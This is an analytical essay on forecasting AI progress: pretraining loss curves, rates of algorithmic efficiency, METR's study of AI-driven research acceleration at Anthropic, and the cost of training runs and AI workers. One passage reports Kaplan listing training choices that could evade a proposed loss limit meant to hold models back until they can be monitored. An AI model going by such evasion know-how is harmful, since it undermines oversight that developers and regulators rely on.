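Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks after OpenAI did. Jared Kaplan was replying to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain loss levels until they could monitor their models better. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so their numbers are on different scales. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan saying that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

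机器之心 lists the losses together with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
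| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Over the whole period, lower loss goes with higher scores, but the relation is much weaker between individual models. Opus 5.5, for example, outscored the internal model from August even though that model predicted text better.

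OpenAI's models show larger gaps, with GPT-4o and o3 scoring 22 points apart at nearly equal loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower. If the floor were 0.5, the Direct Approach would estimate that GPT-4.5 could pass for human over a passage about 7% longer than o3 could, even though o3 is clearly more capable on these tests. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.

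The comparison is a little unfair to the Direct Approach, which was always about imitation, and GPT-4.5 may well be better than o3 at writing like a person. But forecasters care about what a model can do, and since 2024 developers have found ways to improve that without improving imitation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures, and three sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work of that kind.

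These cases mean that a target loss overstates the pretraining a system needs if its developer also uses reinforcement learning. The size of the overstatement depends on the task and cannot be read from the curves, because the capability index combines many tests into one number.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's figures also show the loss suddenly falling faster. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and colleagues there fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the unreleased one (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. According to 机器之心, the plausible speed-up is between about 4 and 10 times.

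Under the Chinchilla law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss remaining above the floor, so if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year. If the floor were 0.5, the earlier rate of decline would match compute growing about 1.3-fold a year, and the later rate about 18-fold. Better algorithms can replace some of that compute, but something must have changed abruptly for the rates to differ this much.

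One explanation for the bend in the curve is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the backlog at once, as the LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The timing fits a model called Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw argues that OpenAI had by then accumulated far more chips than its old training runs used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for that, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each.

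gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. OpenAI's own account is close to it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. He adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, and that a rush of AI-discovered improvements to pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

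If the faster progress comes from a backlog of improvements, the curve should bend back towards its old slope once the backlog runs out. If AI is finding the improvements, the fast rate could last or increase. At the rate since February, OpenAI's released models would take about five or six months to get from 0.761 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with around three years at the old rate. The losses of models released in the first half of 2027 should therefore help show which explanation is right.

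The change might also come partly from how loss is measured, as Ord suspects. GPT-4o and later models use a different tokenizer from GPT-4, and loss per token depends on token length. The switch could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve look flatter than it was. It would not explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

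The choice of test data is a more serious worry. OpenAI warns that its own code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they trained on. By the same logic, if OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rose. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists other choices that change the loss without affecting the finished product, such as how the learning rate falls at the end of training. He raised them as ways to evade a limit, but they could also shift a loss curve by accident.

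Anthropic's figures are a partial check on OpenAI's, since a flaw in OpenAI's test would not affect them. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, and by 0.043 a year from April to November if its strongest internal model is included. That is about a twofold speedup, or less if only released models count. Either something specific to OpenAI, such as its backlog, caused most of OpenAI's sevenfold change, or its test exaggerates the change.

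According to METR's analysis, the improvement in OpenAI's loss sped up far more in 2026 than the capability index did. By contrast, in 2024 and 2025 abilities improved quickly while the loss hardly moved. Some of this mismatch may come from the index itself, because a statistical model sets its scale, and ten points near the top need not be the same gain as ten points near the bottom. Even so, forecasters cannot assume that a given drop in loss always brings the same gain in ability.

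The last step of the Direct Approach, which converts loss to FLOP, is more outdated than the first because its constants describe what a given amount of compute achieved with 2022 methods. Kaplan now considers loss a much better guide to a model's abilities than total training compute. To apply the 2023 figures to a model trained today, a forecaster has to know how much less compute is now needed to reach the same loss.

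## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A training compute requirement holds only for the methods of its reference year. Suppose those methods need C FLOP to reach some level of performance and newer methods need only C/g. The factor g is the gain in *algorithmic efficiency*. The *effective compute* of a training run that uses the newer methods is its physical compute multiplied by g, which is the amount the old methods would need for the same result.

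With 2020 as the reference year, the effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run in late 2026 varies by a factor of ten thousand across three assumed rates of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years, which makes the efficiency multiplier g about 5 after six years and effective compute about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, g is 729 and effective compute is about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, effective compute is about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, half the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

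### How the rate changes a requirement

If efficiency improves r-fold each year, a requirement of R FLOP falls to R/r^t after t years. The table starts from a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, and its last column uses the square-root relation between training compute and running cost.

| Gain per year | Training requirement after five years | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
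| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 2.5 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^13 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 20 times | 3 × 10^23 | 10^11 |

The last row is about what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. Some people have measured rates that high, but it is hard to believe that such a rate could last five years for a system nobody has built yet.

A gain in training efficiency reduces FLOP per token only by the square root of the gain, because the smaller training run uses less text as well as a smaller model. Five years of threefold annual gains cut training compute 243-fold and FLOP per token about 16-fold. Some improvements don't follow this pattern. If better text lets the same model learn from a third as many tokens, training compute falls threefold and FLOP per token stays the same. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce FLOP per token directly, while reasoning training usually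 increases the compute per answer by making answers longer.

### Where the gains come from

What counts as an algorithmic gain varies from one estimate to another.

- *Pretraining.* A better design or optimiser reaches the same loss with fewer operations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the gain from mixture-of-experts models at about twofold.
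- *Data.* Cleaner text teaches a model more per token. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the makers of a newer one, DCLM, reported a tenfold gain.
- *Post-training.* Reinforcement learning and other later stages get more out of the same base model. Ho and Berg estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, at the price of much more computation per answer.
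- *Serving and chip use.* Engineers keep chips from sitting idle or store weights in fewer bits. This saves time and money but does not change the number of operations.

Savings from better chip use belong in the price of a FLOP. A forecaster who also includes them in g counts them twice.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that better methods were cutting training costs about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that his newer figure probably includes double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the usual 60%. Such gains are also limited, since utilisation cannot exceed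 100%.

The post estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, once the basic design and its settings were right. Its author acknowledges never having trained a language model, whereas Amodei sees Anthropic's internal results. Amodei also gave fourfold as the current rate, which may not have held for seven years. Better data could explain part of the difference too, because the post treats it separately.

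### Moving the frontier and catching up

Forecasters often confuse two situations in which efficiency matters. One is progress at the frontier, measured by how much compute today's best model would have taken with older methods. Researchers have to extrapolate this figure from smaller runs, because nobody does an enormous training run with outdated methods.

The other is catching up, which means finding the smallest later training run that matches a level of performance some model has already reached. This is usually easier because developers know the level is attainable and can train on text written by the leading model, a technique called *distillation*.

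Informal estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 suggest that the training compute needed to match an earlier model's performance fell 16- to 60-fold a year. For example, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and about seven and a half months later a Qwen3 model beat it with roughly a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction a year. But the newer model writes so many more tokens per answer that it is more expensive to use, which offsets part of the saving in training.

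These estimates are also unstable. The yearly gain ranges from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the capability level at which it is measured. The highest figure comes from a level that Grok 3, a very large model from xAI, reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. That gap reflects how much compute Grok 3 used for its ability, not a week of algorithmic progress. Excluding Grok 3 and another large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so such outliers do not explain the whole result. Developers have also had more reason to optimise recent models for the tests used, which makes catch-up look faster than it is.

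Forecasters can use catch-up rates to estimate how soon other developers could reproduce a transformative system. These rates are a poor guide to the compute needed for the first such system, because its developer has no stronger model to learn from.

### Gains that grow with scale

The usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in total. Physical training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period.

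The effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate in historical data, because later models had both. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce measured algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contribution of each component. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. The LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, was the dominant kind of network before 2017. It was replaced by the *Transformer*, the attention-based design used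 in the language models in the preceding sections.

Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and better data brought the total to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 2024 figure. They found that the gap arises because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In their experiments, it needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the typical compute budget of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. Moving from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's, whose benefit also grows with scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

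The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The remaining 6.5-fold gap might come from better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation. The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the fits start at 10^16 FLOP, a millionth of the compute budgets they are meant to describe. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the difference between LSTMs and Transformers. But changing the difference in exponents by a quarter either way still left the two scale-dependent changes accounting for most of the total.

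If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on what a forecaster compares new models with. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because every increase in size widens the gap. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

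Developers in 2020 were already using Transformers, the largest item in the historical gain, so that item cannot further lower a requirement stated "with 2020 algorithms". The Chinchilla correction and the smaller changes could lower it by at most 3.7 × 2.6, or nearly tenfold, by 2023, whereas the usual rate of 2.8 times a year would have given about 23-fold over those three years. The smaller figure leaves out post-training, though, and judging by the reasoning models, much of the later progress happened there.

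### Rates from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) measures progress with test scores because prediction loss misses improvements from post-training. A single test is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It fits one number for each model's capability, one for each test's difficulty and one for how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

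They then assumed that capability depends on training compute C in the same way for every model:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, each model's capability and compute give its b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

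e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Since k sits in the exponent, small errors in it matter enormously:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain per year (95% interval) | A requirement of 10^30 FLOP after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 3 × 10^26 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 10^27 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 3 × 10^23 |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The three families together contain only 12 models. Choosing the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

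The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21 and that they lack the data to check. The scores also ignore how much computation a model uses to answer. A reasoning model that runs for a hundred times as long therefore counts as an algorithmic improvement, and the result leaves out its extra running cost.

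Estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year can therefore both be reasonable. The lower figure describes how much more efficiently models learn to predict text, and the higher one describes how much more efficiently developers reach a given test score by any means, including longer answers. The lower figure suits an estimate based on loss, like the Direct Approach, while the higher one is better for an estimate based on what a system can do, provided the forecaster also raises the running cost.

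### Small models as a check

Small models are a useful test of progress because anyone can retrain an old one with new methods. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), more efficient use of chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, by 40-fold together, or about 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is a plausible guess that the author did not test.

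The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Contestants can set a record by using fewer operations or by running them faster. In 2024, they cut the time by 9% just by updating PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* sorts contributions to the speedrun into those by people and those by AI agents, because such a public record might show whether AI is speeding up the research. But speedruns only cover models of a size that hobbyists can afford to train. They would not reveal an idea that only helps at 10^26 FLOP, and they reward tricks that might stop working well below that scale.

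### Whether the rate is constant

Dividing a compute requirement by the same factor every year assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate. The evidence for this is mostly that a straight line fits past progress fairly well on a logarithmic chart.

If algorithmic gains grow with scale, part of the apparent progress over time comes from larger compute budgets. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that this steady growth would make a few big discoveries look like a smooth trend. A shortage of chips or electricity would then slow algorithmic progress along with physical compute. Forecasts that multiply the two trends usually treat them as independent, so they would overestimate both if spending leveled off.

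The record also contains breaks in trend. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 a year before spring 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards, but their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on artificial data that had none. On the three measures that sped up when reasoning models arrived, Epoch AI found both a sudden jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the data cannot settle whether the change was abrupt or smooth.

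A one-time jump in progress and a permanently faster trend imply very different compute requirements five years ahead. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a one-off effect of scaling up reinforcement learning. METR's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. It had been doubling every seven months and then doubled about every three and a half. If growth returned to the old rate after two years, the horizon would stay about ten times above the old trend, a lead equal to about two years of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who assumed that the faster rate was permanent would then overestimate the horizon by more each year.

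### The compute that new algorithms need

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, and how much depends on whether their benefits show up at small scale. With the compute for one 10^26 FLOP run, a developer could run ten thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP or a hundred of 10^24. Small experiments are enough to test an idea that saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that this was true of most of the components they tested.

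Small-scale experiments are not enough to judge an idea whose benefit grows with scale. Suppose a change makes training 10% less efficient at 10^22 FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows as C^0.1, where C is training compute. At 10^26 FLOP it would be 2.3 times as efficient as the old method, yet a laboratory that tested it only at 10^22 would discard it. The Chinchilla rule is a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Kaplan's advice was not corrected until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge, and because finding it required training many large models.

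This favours companies with the most chips, which can discover such methods and use them at the scale where they help. It also means effective compute depends on past spending on experiments, which is not included in the FLOP count of the final run. If that spending stops growing, g may grow more slowly even if the number of researchers doubles.

AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress by proposing and running many more experiments. They would still need chips for the experiments, so the speedup would depend on how scarce compute already is.

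### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on this question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

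The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the same statistical method as the Rosetta Stone paper. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

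METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, so better methods, including data and reinforcement learning, must account for nearly all of it. On the scale of the Rosetta Stone formula, the frontier gained about 0.55 a year, 0.30 from algorithms and 0.25 from compute. If the total rises 1.9-fold to 1.05 and compute still contributes 0.25, algorithms must contribute 0.80. With k at 0.168, that is a gain in efficiency of more than a hundredfold a year.

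Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have become a hundred times more efficient in a year. The conversion probably no longer holds, because k comes from older Llama models and test scores now rise for reasons that have little to do with the size of a pretraining run. METR's 1.9 measures how fast scores improve, so a forecaster should not use it as the rate of algorithmic efficiency in a formula for training requirements.

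METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Some of its evidence is subjective. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Individual productivity is a poor guide to the pace of a whole company, where people wait for experiments to finish and for each other. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa used a less subjective figure, that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

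METR saw no sign that a lack of compute for experiments, data or new ideas would stop progress in the following year. It said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster, Chan and Huamani report. METR's team members also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

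### Late reinforcement learning as an explanation

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause for Anthropic's speedup. Frontier progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their progress also sped up about twofold. If AI assistance had caused a separate acceleration, nostalgebraist argues, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as it did originally. Instead each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic's speedup might just be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

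The timing supports this, and so does METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. The objection depends on the scale of reinforcement learning, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, well before the break. Anthropic may have started using reinforcement learning heavily only later, but the public evidence does not show when.

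Two facts are harder to explain by a switch to reinforcement learning. First, Anthropic's pretraining loss began to fall about twice as fast after April 2026, and reinforcement learning does not lower pretraining loss. But this happened half a year after the break in test scores, so it may have a separate cause. Second, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. A single switch to a new training method should make the trend steeper but still straight, whereas AI that improves its successors should make it curve upwards. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence of a curve.

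If algorithmic progress cuts a compute requirement by a factor of 3 each year, the requirement falls from 10^30 FLOP to 10^26 FLOP in 8.4 years. Doubling the pace of progress raises the yearly factor to 9, and the same fall takes 4.2 years if the faster pace lasts. If progress returns to the old rate after one year, the fall takes 7.4 years.

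## The price of a training run and of an AI worker

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $270 million at late-2026 chip rental prices. The same chips could then run enough copies of the finished model to do the work of between a few thousand and several hundred thousand people. Most of that range comes from how much text a copy has to read and write to finish a job.

### What a FLOP costs

Most leading developers rent at least some of their chips, so rent is the simplest guide to the price of computation. The bill for a run is the training compute C divided by the useful FLOP that a dollar buys:

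cost = C / (3,600 × R × u / P)

R is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilisation and P is the rent per chip-hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for Nvidia's H100 on 28 November, but does not name the index behind that figure. The better-documented index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a weighted average of rents across cloud companies and marketplaces, stayed close to that figure, between $2.79 and $2.90, from July 2025 to March 2026.

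At 30% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^18 useful FLOP per hour, so a dollar buys 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 93 million chip-hours and costs about $270 million. At the 56.5% utilisation that Google reported for LaMDA, the same run would cost $145 million.

The formula predicts that training DeepSeek-V3, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about 3.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It priced them at $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.6 million.

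The bill depends a good deal on the chip and the date. The table assumes 30% utilisation throughout:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $610 million |
| H100, November 2026 | $2.95 | $270 million |
| B200, November 2026 | $9.52 | $380 million |
| H200, November 2026 | $6.88 | $640 million |

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, yet it rents for more than twice as much. The higher price makes sense if buyers want the H200 for serving models, where memory is often the bottleneck, but it makes the chip a poor choice for buying FLOP.

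The price of the newer B200 is less certain. SemiAnalysis listed it at $3.68 an hour in April, so either rents more than doubled in seven months or the two price series measure different things. A real rise is plausible, because Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX was still charging smaller customers $10 to $12 an hour for chips of that generation after a price cut.

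A training run also needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and such chips may cost more than average. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and were rising for large, well-networked ones. His company rents out such blocks, so he has an interest in calling them scarce, but the distinction is sensible.

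Cost is proportional to compute. At the H100 rate, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost $27 billion, and a run of 10^31 FLOP would cost $27 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

### What the final run leaves out

A developer usually cannot rent a large cluster for only as long as one run takes. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 39,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, and renting them for a full year costs $1 billion. Leading companies sign much bigger contracts. Sen reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029, with payments expected to reach $3.1 billion a month. One month at that rate would cover eleven runs of 10^26 FLOP.

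Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute spending at $16 billion in 2025 and its planned spending for 2026 at $50 billion. A $270 million run is 1.7% of the 2025 figure and about 0.5% of the 2026 figure. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, which together could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two and a half days. Most of that capacity serves users or runs experiments. The price of a single run excludes those experiments, just as DeepSeek's $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and failed attempts.

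Staff are another large cost. METR considers $300,000 a year a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. A thousand people on that salary would cost $300 million a year, slightly more than the run. Leading laboratories pay experienced researchers far more.

The $270 million is therefore the cost of one more run for a company that already has the chips, the staff and a working training method. A newcomer would have to spend several times as much to produce the same model.

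### Two ways to count the compute of a worker

Forecasters estimate the running cost of an AI worker either from the brain's computation or from tokens. The brain method uses Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain. One H100 provides that at peak speed, so a worker would cost $2.95 an hour if the chip never idled and about $9.80 at 30% utilisation.

The token method multiplies a person's speed by the model's FLOP per token. Nobody knows how fast people think in tokens. Cotra's subjective second holds three or four words, or about five tokens, while the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumes about 13 tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second, the Chinchilla-optimal model from a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

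10 × 1.8 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This is 55 times less than the brain estimate, and at 30% utilisation it costs 18 cents an hour.

The two methods give such different figures because they estimate the cost of different systems. The brain figure is for a system with all of a person's abilities, whatever its design. The token figure is for one model, which has less than 1/300 as many parameters as Cotra's brain-sized network. The brain estimate is far too high if that model can do a person's job, but otherwise 18 cents an hour is the cost of a system that can't replace a worker.

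### How many copies the training cluster could run

The cluster that trains the 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days performs about 1.2 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s. Dividing this by the FLOP per token gives 6.3 million tokens a second, which matches the 3D tokens that the training compute could process, spread over 100 days. That is enough to run about 630,000 workers at 10 tokens a second each.

That count is too simple in four ways:

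- *Utilisation.* On Erdil's estimate, chips run at about 17% of peak speed when they write text, not 30%.
- *Reading.* An agent might read 25 new tokens for every token it writes. Even at 50% of peak speed, the reading takes far more chip time than the writing.
- *Model design.* With DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 training tokens per active parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a mixture-of-experts model with about 200 billion active parameters. It needs 4.5 times less arithmetic per token.
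- *Reasoning.* The table assumes that a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens as a person would need for the same result.

Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it, except the last, which uses the brain estimate instead:

| Assumption | Copies running at once | Chip rent per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens a second, 30% utilisation | 630,000 | $0.18 |
| Writing at 17% utilisation | 360,000 | $0.32 |
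| Reading 25 tokens for each one written | 38,000 | $3.00 |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 170,000 | $0.70 |
| Ten times as many tokens as a person | 17,000 | $6.70 |
| Brain estimate, 30% utilisation | 12,000 | $9.80 |

The last two rows are close only by coincidence, since several of the factors could easily be off by 3x or more. Reading input matters most, and an agent that can reuse stored keys and values for most of its input would fall somewhere between the second and third rows. The table also leaves out the extra attention arithmetic in long contexts.

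However, a copy of the AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so each copy supplies the hours of more than four employees.

### Measured serving costs

The mixture-of-experts row is probably too optimistic. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by a company that tracks chip rents, calculates what it costs to serve two open models on rented hardware. Llama 2 70B is dense, with 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion active parameters, so it needs about 14 times less arithmetic per token. The figures are chip rent per million output tokens:

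| Chip | Llama 2 70B, full use | Llama 2 70B, realistic use | gpt-oss-120b, full use | gpt-oss-120b, realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.75 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.68 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.39 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

The 2N rule works well for the dense model. If an H100 rented at $2.95 an hour ran at its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic alone would cost 11 cents per million tokens. The realistic figure of 68 cents implies 17% utilisation, which matches Erdil's estimate for a similar model.

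For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives less than one cent, but the realistic figure is 64 cents. The model needs 14 times less arithmetic than the dense model, yet it costs almost as much to serve on the H100 and the B200. Differences in tuning may be part of the reason, because Ornn took the A100 and H100 results for this model from third-party tests instead of the industry's standard benchmark. The A100, an older and slower chip, does serve it for less than half the price of the dense model. Still, a forecaster who divides the cost of a worker by the saving in active parameters will underestimate that cost. Without any such saving, the number of copies in the table falls from 17,000 to about 3,800, at $30 an hour each.

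### Running copies on the training hardware

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That implies that training takes about 10^16 times as many FLOP as running one copy for a second. For the 10^26 FLOP model, the ratio on the uncorrected count is only 5.5 × 10^12, enough to run about 170,000 copies for a year.

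Karnofsky's number is much higher because he assumed a larger training run. The number of copies grows with the square root of training compute, so a Chinchilla-optimal run would need about 3 × 10^32 FLOP to supply several hundred million copies. If better algorithms make human-level AI possible with 10^26 FLOP, there will be far fewer copies of the first system than he described. An extra 170,000 workers would still greatly enlarge any single field of research, but would barely change a world labour force of billions.

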